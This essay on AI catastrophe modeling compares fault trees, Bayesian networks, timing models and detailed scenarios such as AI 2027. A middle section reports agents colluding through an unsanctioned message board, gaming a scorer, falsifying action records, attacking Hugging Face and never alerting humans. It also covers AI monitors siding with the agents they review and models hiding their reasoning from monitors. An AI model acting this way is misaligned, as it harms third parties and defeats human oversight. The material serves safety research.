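Each condition is either true or false, and Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain. Where they didn't know whether one failure was enough or several had to happen together, they labelled the connection "AND/OR?" and suggested running the model both ways. Later modellers could usefully do the same. In the six-factor example, replacing one "or" with "and" cut the number of takeovers from six to two.

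The tree includes some deployment choices. Containment can mean confinement, such as keeping the AI disconnected from the outside world, which strictly limits its permissions. It can also mean that other AIs stop a dangerous one, which requires more than one AI and probably more than one set of goals. But the tree doesn't include shared memory or common descent, so it can't show whether those other AIs would side with the dangerous one.

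Barrett and Baum's model also covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which a superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and then causes a disaster with it. They assume for the sake of the analysis that losing control isn't a catastrophe in itself, which excludes the milder version of gradual disempowerment by definition.

Researchers have more recently tried to quantify the risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modeling as mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and severe each path is. They complain that most public estimates measure only what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is a reason for concern, but we can't tell from it who will attack whom or whether the attack will work.

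In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two ways to model AI risk. The first starts from specific scenarios, such as a type of criminal attacking a type of target. Analysts estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, then ask experts how much AI changes each number. They run many simulations with different values to get a range of expected damage per year.

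The second model uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The output could be the probability that a threat crosses a regulator's limit. Defences can also be factors, so a modeller could add a reviewer or a restriction on permissions without changing the method.

Jackson and colleagues describe several unsolved problems, and some of them would be especially serious for deployment:

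- The tables grow very quickly. A factor with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each one.
- An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops. But if people rely more on AI, they may give it wider permissions, which makes them rely on it even more.
- Nobody agrees on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and results from different kinds are hard to compare.
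- The data are weak. Tests show that an ability exists but not how often it leads to harm, incident reports are patchy, and experts need evidence of their own to base their judgements on.
- Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that could be related.

The number of lineages would matter for the last problem, because two reviewers from one lineage may make the same mistakes. A model that assumes their mistakes are independent would then underestimate how often sabotage gets past both of them, and its users may never notice the error.

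Jackson and colleagues concentrate on people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cover only part of the risk of losing control. This focus makes sense because there is some evidence about cyberattacks and none about AI takeovers. But it means the most developed methods are furthest from the questions that *AI 2027* raises.

### What a combined model would need

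The table compares the inputs and outputs of these models. It also includes GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, in which investment pays for computing power, which automates more work and brings in more investment. Epoch AI warns that GATE's numerical predictions are unreliable and recommends using the model mainly for general lessons.

| Model | What users can vary | Output | Deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
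| AI Futures Model | Computing power, staff, coding ability, research taste, difficulty of finding ideas | Dates of milestones | Almost none |
| GATE | Investment, computing power, automation | Effects on the economy | None in its central loop |
| Barrett and Baum's fault tree | True-or-false conditions and how they combine | Combinations that lead to catastrophe | Confinement, and AIs that stop other AIs |
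| Scenario-based risk models | Frequency of attacks, success of each step, damage | Expected harm | Only where they affect a step |
| Bayesian networks | Causes, defences and the links between them | Chance of crossing a risk limit | Possible, if someone adds them |

Timing models therefore cover speed in detail but don't calculate whether a catastrophe follows, or by which route. METR also treated speed and catastrophic risk separately. On the same day as its report on acceleration, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, judgements that both needed evidence beyond a date.

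Speed still matters to the outcome. It determines how long people have to notice a problem, and how much a two-month lead is worth. A combined model could take the level of AI ability in each month from a timing model and add these inputs:

- the number of lineages near the frontier, and how strongly their faults correlate;
- whether copies share memory, and how much of their communication people can read;
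- who reviews the AIs' work, what share they can check, and how often they miss sabotage;
- the AIs' permissions, with rules for when companies widen them;
- how long a model works inside its developer before outsiders can test it;
- whether one agent does the whole job or separate services do parts of it;
- the AIs' goals, the gap between competitors, and what people do after a warning.

The combined model would also need separate outputs for takeover, gradual loss of control and misuse, and at least one outcome in which people notice the problem and fix it.

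Deployment also affects speed, so adding these inputs to the end of a timing model wouldn't be enough. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the readable model speeds up research much less than Agent-4 would have. Careful review and outside testing also take time. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has conditioned its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates therefore assume that nobody accepts a slower deployment arrangement because it is safer.

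## Evidence from AI agents in experiments and in use

Some of today's AI agents already work under the arrangements that catastrophe scenarios assume, so people can observe what happens. This evidence can narrow the range of values that an ensemble runs for a factor, or change how much weight readers give to the runs with each value. A flood planner, for example, might drop falling sea levels from the range but keep a three-metre rise and treat it as unlikely. Narrowing a range takes stronger evidence, because the results can't show what would happen at a value nobody runs. For AI, the evidence would also have to hold for systems far more capable than the ones people have tested.

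### Do copies of one model act together?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

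The agents weren't trying to take over anything. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve as intended, and agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They worked together to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI hadn't set up this check. METR used an AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. The AI counted 97 that hoped to learn about the scorer and 21 that wrote about helping their peers or the group, but METR had no time to inspect this count closely.

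The total of 1,200 includes every agent that used the message board over about five days, but the attack got going only on July 11. Many of the 500 agents not counted in the 700 had probably finished before then or started too late. So 700 out of 1,200 can't be read as a refusal rate of about 40%, which would be fairly good news.

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
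| All those OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | A few per cent at most |
| Used the message board, July 8–13 | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

The last row is the best measure of willingness. The first row is a very weak measure of it, because most of the agents in that row may never have come across the board.

Some agents refused some or all of the activity. METR quotes one that recognised it as malicious and stayed out, and another that carried on but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The copies also sometimes restrained each other, but only on details. One agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea after a peer vetoed it.

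A conspiracy like Agent-4's depends on no copy reporting it, so METR's most important finding may be that no agent told a human about the hacking or cheating. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found only three to six, though agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Agents might behave quite differently in a deployment that gave each of them a clear channel for reports, and a developer could test that with little effort.

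The group organized itself more like an improvised office than a single mind. While one prominent agent was active, it handed out roughly 10% of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest, which purely selfish agents wouldn't do. The agents also interfered with each other. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object before taking a risky step. Another accidentally impersonated a peer, and several agents then started signing their messages cryptographically.

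The incident also shows that when modellers specify deployment, a factor such as "copies can communicate" should describe what the copies can do in practice, whatever the designers intended. These copies were supposed to have separate memories and no contact, yet agents were using an internal system to communicate. On July 6 OpenAI replaced that system, which erased the earlier messages, but two days later new agents were posting again.

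We can't tell how much of the cooperation came from the agents' shared origin, because there was no group of unrelated agents to compare them with. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Agents often understood messages that seem far too cryptic to follow, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing similar work. But one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and unrelated agents with the same training might have joined just as readily. The obvious experiment is to repeat the exercise in a sealed environment with agents from several developers.

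This evidence is strong enough that modellers can no longer assume copies with separate tasks will work separately just because nobody asked them to cooperate. *AI 2027* makes a much stronger assumption, that copies would work together for months towards a goal of their own. The incident supports that assumption only somewhat, because these agents shared a short-term problem, cooperated for a few days, and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. More capable agents might coordinate better, but developers might also train them to refuse. The six-factor takeover model assumed that one lineage acts as one agent, and a better version would make whether it does so another factor.

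### Are separately trained models independent?

METR's investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, a copy's summary didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious, and a second copy then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR couldn't rule out that Sol was misleading them on purpose.

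*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that monitoring typically uses one frontier AI agent to watch another. A monitor from a different company seems safer, provided that separately trained models make different mistakes.

AI models often make the same mistakes on exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A company that compared two models' answers and investigated whenever they differed would catch about 40% of the questions that both models got wrong in the first dataset,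 compared with 67% if their wrong answers were random.

A shared origin matters more in the second dataset than in the first. In the first, coming from the same company raises the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raises it by more than 5. In the second, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, and accuracy matters less.

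The first dataset also shows how easy it is to miscount lineages by counting companies. Two closely related Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared errors also distort reviews. When the researchers had the best model from each company grade the rest, each judge overrated weaker models, especially related ones, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong. In *AI 2027* a weaker model checks a stronger one, so underrating would tend to produce false alarms, which people may learn to ignore.

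Asking many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting is probably the wrong way to use several lineages for safety, because it ignores a lone model's objection. A company could have a person review every case where any model objects, but it would have to handle many more false alarms.

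Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because certain wrong options are so tempting that nearly any model would choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's shared wrong answers with how often the remaining models agree on the same question. Answer format can also create a false pattern. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked across 24 models for groups of questions that they got right or wrong together, as might happen if several models lacked the same knowledge. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The little that remained was partly due to two pairs of near-duplicates. This doesn't contradict the agreement figures, because Ali studied which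 questions models fail, not which wrong answers they choose. But two models that both tend to choose option A will sometimes agree on a wrong answer without sharing a misconception.

Exams measure honest mistakes but don't test whether an AI reviewer would cover for another AI. The closest evidence on that concerns cheating. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Separate training at different companies hasn't removed this fault. However, these findings don't show whether a model that cheats on its own test would also help a competitor's model cheat.

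The evidence justifies dropping the assumption that AIs make honest mistakes completely independently of each other. But tests must still cover the whole range of assumptions about how willing AIs from different lineages are to collude, from never to always. The cheating results should only make people less confident that a reviewer from another company is safe.

### Can people still read what agents think and say?

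In 2025 there was good reason to think people would be able to read an AI's most dangerous plans. Language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the design of these models forces long chains of reasoning to pass through this text. The most severe harms would probably require sophisticated planning, which should therefore appear there. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues still regard the chain of thought as the most informative signal a monitor has, and think that watching actions alone isn't enough.

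So it matters how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount has risen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes tests in which AISI gave models maths problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A 40-minute maths problem is still much easier than a plan that unfolds over months, so the 2025 argument may hold for the worst cases. But the argument doesn't specify how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its working, and that threshold seems to be rising quickly.

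AISI also asked models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models do this better than older ones, but they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this without being asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who report these results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They still consider monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

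Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes. Models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers say both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

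The Hugging Face transcripts are much more reassuring on this point. Agents openly wrote that the attack was outside their task and explained why they were joining anyway, and METR reconstructed their motives largely from this text. Some agents falsified records of their actions to fool the scorer, but they didn't seem to try to alter their reasoning.

The larger obstacle was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the board messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand more pages, which were also hard to follow. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, notes that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The fact that the messages were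 readable was not enough to stop the practice.

A model of AI takeover should therefore include both whether people could understand the text and how much of it anyone checks in time, whereas most stories have only one factor. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, weaker models read every message that Agent-4's copies send. That might work, but METR's experience suggests the result depends heavily on how good the weaker models are at this task.

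For the systems of late 2026, tests can drop the assumptions that people can read all of a model's reasoning or none of it, because people can read much of it but not all. For more capable systems, tests must still cover the full range, with more weight than before on the unreadable end. The readable end should stay partly because a company could still reject an architecture that improves unwritten reasoning, or a government could forbid it, even if the trend is toward less readable reasoning.

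### Is there one clear leader, and who sees its models first?

The best current measurement of the gaps between developers compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, perform about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

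Both of those models are Chinese, so this is also rough evidence about the gap between the countries. A gap of four to seven months is wider than DeepCent's two-month gap in *AI 2027*, but narrower than the best open models' lag of a year or two in that story. A company with that lead could pause for a few months and still be ahead, whereas OpenBrain's committee thought such a pause was too risky.

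That calculation has two large limitations. It covers only hacking, and it compares release dates, when a company may have used its best model privately for some time before releasing it. If the American leader holds its models back for three months and the Chinese developers release theirs at once, the real gap is seven to ten months. If only the Chinese developers hold models back for three months, it's one to four months. Public rankings can also show that several companies have released models of similar ability, but not how far ahead any of them is in private.

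One dominant lineage looks less likely than it did when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario. AISI's recent tests cover frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Kokotajlo no longer expects any company to get a lead as big as OpenBrain's. But this doesn't rule out a single leader, because OpenBrain's big lead opens up during an intelligence explosion, and today's gaps are weak evidence about what would happen then. A merger or a government project could also reduce the number of lineages within months, regardless of technical progress.

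The evidence is firmer that models do a lot of work inside a company before outsiders see them, if outsiders ever do. OpenAI ran the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack at great scale, though it wasn't intended for release. The attack shows that such a model can still affect people outside the company. It doesn't show that this was OpenAI's strongest model, since METR describes the model's persistence and not its overall ability. METR also couldn't query the model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

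AISI tests some frontier models before their public release. It identifies one of the latest only by a code name, DERWENT, and hasn't disclosed who made it. *AI 2027* barely considers this middle case, in which a government body knows about a model's faults but the public may not know whose model it is. Developers may also use a model internally before AISI tests it, so it may already have spent weeks writing its developer's code or helping to train its successor.

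A realistic range for this factor therefore excludes a world in which no powerful model is ever used in private. The range should still run from a few days of private use to permanent secrecy, because the incident shows that private use happens but not how long it usually lasts. Developers could make the range much narrower by publishing the dates when their staff began using each model for work and when outsiders first tested it.

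## Detailed stories and robustness analysis: what each loses and how to combine them

Experiments and incidents can narrow the range of some deployment premises, but most premises remain open. A writer can respond by picking one value for each premise and telling that story in full. An analyst can instead run every combination of values through a simple model, without writing a story.

Each detail in a story gives readers something else to check for consistency, but also makes the whole story less likely to come true. A story with four details has six pairs of details that could contradict each other, and a story with 20 has 190. But if each detail is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that the whole story is right falls from 66% with four details to 12% with 20.

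### Why detail makes a story less likely

For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is the chance of B if A is true. That chance can't be more than 100%, so adding a claim can never make the whole more probable. This is the conjunction rule. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Claim | Chance, given the claims above | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
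| An AI takes over by 2040 | 10% | 10% |
| It is the leading company's model | 60% | 6% |
| Its copies plotted in a memory that people can't read | 50% | 3% |
| A rival had stolen an earlier version | 20% | 0.6% |

The full story is about 17 times less likely than its first line. The chance of a takeover is still 10%, because takeovers that happen in other ways account for the remaining 9.4%. Showing that the story is improbable therefore doesn't show that a takeover is improbable.

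People often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't raise its probability. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high.

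People make the same mistake as the forecasters even when they see both claims side by side. The mistake therefore doesn't depend on using two different groups, though the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of forecasters of a real danger that the first had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of a new group made the mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men. The link between age and heart attacks seems to cause much of the error. This is a problem for scenarios, because a good scenario writer links every event to the one before.

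The wording of the question greatly affects the error rate. When the researchers asked for percentages of the men surveyed, 65% of students gave the combination a higher figure than the heart attacks alone. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Scenario writers could likewise ask readers to imagine 100 futures in which an AI takes over and say how many involve a stolen model.

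This wouldn't cure the habit. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Burdensome Details* that someone who spots the error in a direct comparison may still make it elsewhere. Readers of a published scenario aren't given a shorter version to compare it with.

### Futures that are easy to imagine

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggest in *The Simulation Heuristic* that this happens because people often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily a rough mental simulation reaches it. They expected this habit to produce several biases, but offered these as hypotheses because there was little research at the time.

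One possible bias is a preference for stories with dramatic turning points over slow, incremental change. If readers have this preference, they will tend to find the committee vote in *AI 2027* more believable than gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their leverage over decades and no single event is decisive. They would then favour one deployment architecture over another for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

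Another is a preference for outcomes with one plausible path over outcomes with many unlikely paths. This makes plans look too good. Suppose a plan could fail in 30 independent ways, each with a 3% chance. No single failure makes a convincing story, but the chance of at least one happening is 60%.

Their experiment on "undoing" the past is also relevant to finding the premises a conclusion depends on. Students read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car, and completed the family's thought "If only...". In a version where he had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route and two changed the time he left work. In a version where he had left early, 16 changed the time and eight changed the route. Nobody in either group wished that he had reached the crossing a few seconds sooner, which would also have saved him.

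People looking for what caused an outcome tend to imagine changing whatever was unusual and ignore whatever seemed normal. Scenario writers may do the same when deciding which assumptions matter. The theft of a model is an obvious event to question, but they could easily overlook the assumption that each country has one AI that matters, because it seems normal.

### The case for writing it all down

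Detailed scenarios are still worth writing because they can expose faults that vague plans hide, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues. Scenario scrutiny means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which it works. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives.

The best example comes from a scenario the group drafted, in which they wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either country had a superhuman coder. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of this technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They could have written "negotiate a verified pause" as a bullet point without ever noticing this problem. Noticing it also changed the group's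 real-world priorities.

The group gives other examples of plans that look worse in detail:

- **Beating China to AGI.** The blogger Gwern asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The options include sabotaging China's projects, selling it the technology, and simply enjoying the economic growth, and they lead to very different worlds.
- **Retraining workers.** This has helped after earlier waves of automation, but a general AI might also learn the jobs that people retrain for.
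- **Making developers liable for harm.** In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either keep using a model it doesn't trust or give up its lead. A liability law might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it barely affects that decision.

The liability example depends heavily on the choice of story. Someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a plausible scenario in which the courts survive, victims sue, and developers become more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says a benefit of scenarios is that they let people argue about which future is more plausible. It also suggests a sensible test for modest policies, in which a supporter writes a story where the policy makes a difference, then asks how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to write it.

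Asking about incentives can also mislead. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim rather than their country's interests, and pointed to recent tariffs. The group thinks people in a story may act against their interests, but the writer should say why.

The AI Futures Project treats passing the test as a minimum requirement, like asking a construction firm to submit a blueprint with its bid. A story in which a policy works shows only that the policy works under at least one set of assumptions. In the six-premise takeover model, for example, an unrelated reviewer stops a misaligned lineage with wide permissions only if people can also read the AIs' messages. A writer who happened to assume readable messages would produce a story in which independent review succeeds and every step makes sense.

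### What the story leaves unmarked

The group acknowledges three drawbacks of its method. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. Writing one can make people more confident while they're still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also anchor on it, continuing to treat it as the starting point even when other futures are about as likely.

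The main weakness of a detailed story for testing robustness is that readers can't tell which details its ending depends on. They also can't tell how confident the writers are in each step, because people don't want to read a story interrupted by probabilities, such as a 38% chance that the government nationalises AI. As a result, debate can get stuck on a detail that makes no difference to the ending.

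The AI Futures Project recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. These help with confidence but do little to identify which details the conclusions depend on, because a writer can defend an assumption at length without working out what would happen if it were false. To counter anchoring, the group recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. But it spent most of a year on its next big scenario, and at that rate covering the 64 combinations of six yes-or-no premises would take until about 2090. Short scenarios are more realistic, and the group says even a single page is better than nothing.

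### AI 2040 as a test of the method

That next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was the group's recommendation from July 2026. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and China hadn't agreed to delay it.

Kokotajlo explained the plan to Lawfare in August. Companies would do all new AI research and training in data centres where foreign inspectors could watch, and would publish what they did. Separate data centres would serve customers privately, and the connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training. Publishing the research would let outsiders check for dangerous methods, and would help more companies and countries catch up, so that no one group controlled all the best AI.

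That deployment architecture has more lineages near the frontier and far more outside review than the one in *AI 2027*. However, if every company trains its models by the same published recipe, the models may share many faults. They would then be worse at checking each other than the number of lineages suggests.

The plan also shows one way that more detail can make success more likely. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has compared a large stock of computing power to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, the race would restart with much more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it roughly ten times as fast. The plan therefore gives both countries kill switches for the new data centres. As a cruder alternative, the US could build its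 centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

Suppose the agreement has a 70% chance of lasting, and the kill switches have a 50% chance of preventing a race if it doesn't. Then the plan avoids a race 85% of the time, compared with 70% without the switches. By the conjunction rule, any complete story about the switches is still less likely than a vaguer one, but the switches make the plan more likely to succeed because they give it another way to work. A longer document can therefore describe a stronger or a weaker plan, depending on whether the extra detail adds backups or more things that all have to go right.

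Critics have questioned several premises:

- **The order of events.** Almost nothing important happens in the story until the US and China make their deal. Kokotajlo now thinks this may have been a mistake, because serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier.
- **The framing.** Richard Ngo argues that the scenario reinforces a harmful idea of a race with China, when a race that ends in loss of control has no winner. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may be right.
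- **Private ownership.** A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the US government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, which might be popular and for which there are legal precedents.
- **Published research.** Some forum readers worry that open publication could help someone find a method so efficient that it needs no large data centre. Defenders reply that most improvements in algorithms depend on having a lot of computing power.

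These criticisms are useful, and people could make them because the scenario was specific. The question about private ownership bears directly on deployment, since a government takeover could merge several lineages into one. But we can't tell from the list how much each premise matters, and nobody can work out by reading the story more closely whether the plan would survive a nationalised American industry, one efficient algorithm, or both together.

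The scenario also can't test whether governments would adopt the plan, because it assumes they do. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo put the chance of adoption at 18%, up from 15% before the Hugging Face incident. Assuming adoption seems like a fair way to present a recommendation, as long as readers see that estimate along with the story.

### The case against storylines

Energy researchers had a version of this argument years earlier. In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the common practice of describing the future of energy through a few detailed storylines without probabilities. Forecasts of energy use and emissions had been systematically overconfident, and storylines were meant to help by opening people's minds. Morgan and Keith argued that storylines were more likely to narrow people's thinking, because adding detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder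 for readers to think of other ways to reach the same outcome.

Past long-term forecasts of US energy demand were considerably overconfident. Schweizer, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, cites a finding that they were on average nearly 75% too high.

Schweizer, who studied under Morgan, instead looked for reasons why electricity demand in 2050 might be extremely high or low. In the high case, a hotter and drier climate leads people to run more air conditioning, desalinate water and switch to electric vehicles. Plug-in hybrids alone add about 40% to a simple projection of past trends. In the low case, the climate stays mild and greater efficiency cuts expected demand by 40%. The resulting range was much wider than that of the US government's projections. Some of the difference must come from the longer time span, since the official projections stopped at 2030.

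Both of Schweizer's cases are brief stories, so they aren't a reason to give up stories. Schweizer started from an extreme outcome and collected reasons for it, whereas a scenario writer usually starts from the present and follows one path forward. Somebody could do the same as Schweizer for AI deployment by starting from "no catastrophe by 2050" and looking for as many ways to reach it as possible.

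*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) applies similar criticisms to scenarios about AI and security. It reports that in 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for surprise attacks encourages governments to keep missiles ready to launch at once, which makes accidental war more likely. If most AI scenarios feature one company with a secret model, governments could similarly prepare for that arrangement and neglect others.

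Their proposed solution is less convincing. They want scenarios to rewrite the future as little as possible, and to avoid relying on machine learning methods that don't exist yet or on a coming "singularity". In 2020, that rule would have excluded much of what AI systems can do today. It guards against far-fetched stories by assuming that progress will be unsurprising, and the scenarios' conclusions then depend on that assumption.

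### Many routes to one outcome

An outcome can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. For example, five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 23% chance that at least one happens. This is a standard reply to people who dismiss catastrophe because every catastrophe story is improbable.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two well-known examples. Joseph Carlsmith treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, while Nate Soares treats catastrophe as something that any of several conditions could cause. Either format can mislead by itself, because the estimated probability falls as the modeller adds conditions to a Carlsmith-style model and rises as the modeller adds routes to a Soares-style one.

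Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the habit of splitting an outcome into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* shows that five stages at 80% each give a combined probability of only about a third.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages is valid under the conjunction rule, but people can multiply the wrong probabilities. They may include a stage that isn't necessary, such as an AI escaping from its data centre when it could gain power by staying. They may also forget that each probability should assume all the earlier stages have happened, which may make the world very different from the one they are used to.

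A made-up example shows how large this second error can be. Suppose there's a 50% chance that AI companies are careless and a 50% chance that they are careful. A disaster has five stages. Each has a 95% chance of happening if companies are careless and a 25% chance if they are careful. Averaged over both cases, each stage has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives about 8%. But the true probability is

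0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 39%

The stages tend to happen together because they have a common cause. A company that has blundered through the first two stages is probably careless and will probably blunder through the rest. The quick calculation was wrong by a factor of five even though every average in it was correct.

People can also overestimate the risk by listing one route under several names, or by treating routes as independent when a single safeguard would block them all. In the example, a government that forced every company to be careful would cut the risk from 39% to about 0.1%.

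A reader of *AI 2027* could therefore find the story too believable because its events fit together so well, or could multiply the probabilities of its steps and conclude that the danger is negligible, when the calculation applies only to that particular story. An ensemble of scenarios helps with both errors because it contains many routes to catastrophe and lets the analyst vary a common cause such as carelessness. Someone still has to supply the probabilities.

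### What users get from scenarios, models and games

There is less evidence on how people use these methods than argument about them. Parker and colleagues interviewed experts about qualitative scenarios and scenarios produced by scenario discovery. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, which means deciding what a problem includes. They thought the scenarios from scenario discovery contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices.

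They ran two experiments on boxes that merge several factors into one, which can make a box simpler and more accurate. Users liked this mainly when the merged factors were similar in kind. A company's lead and the length of a pause would be similar in this way, since both are measured in months.

These results favour using both methods, at different stages. But they measure what people preferred and found useful, and a scenario could be popular without improving anyone's decisions.

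Tabletop exercises are somewhere between a story and an ensemble, because each game produces one story but different players can take the game in different directions. The AI Futures Project values its own exercises partly because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the scenarios are less likely to depend on a character ignoring their incentives. Exercises can also expose practical gaps. Montgomery and Nelson describe Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash.

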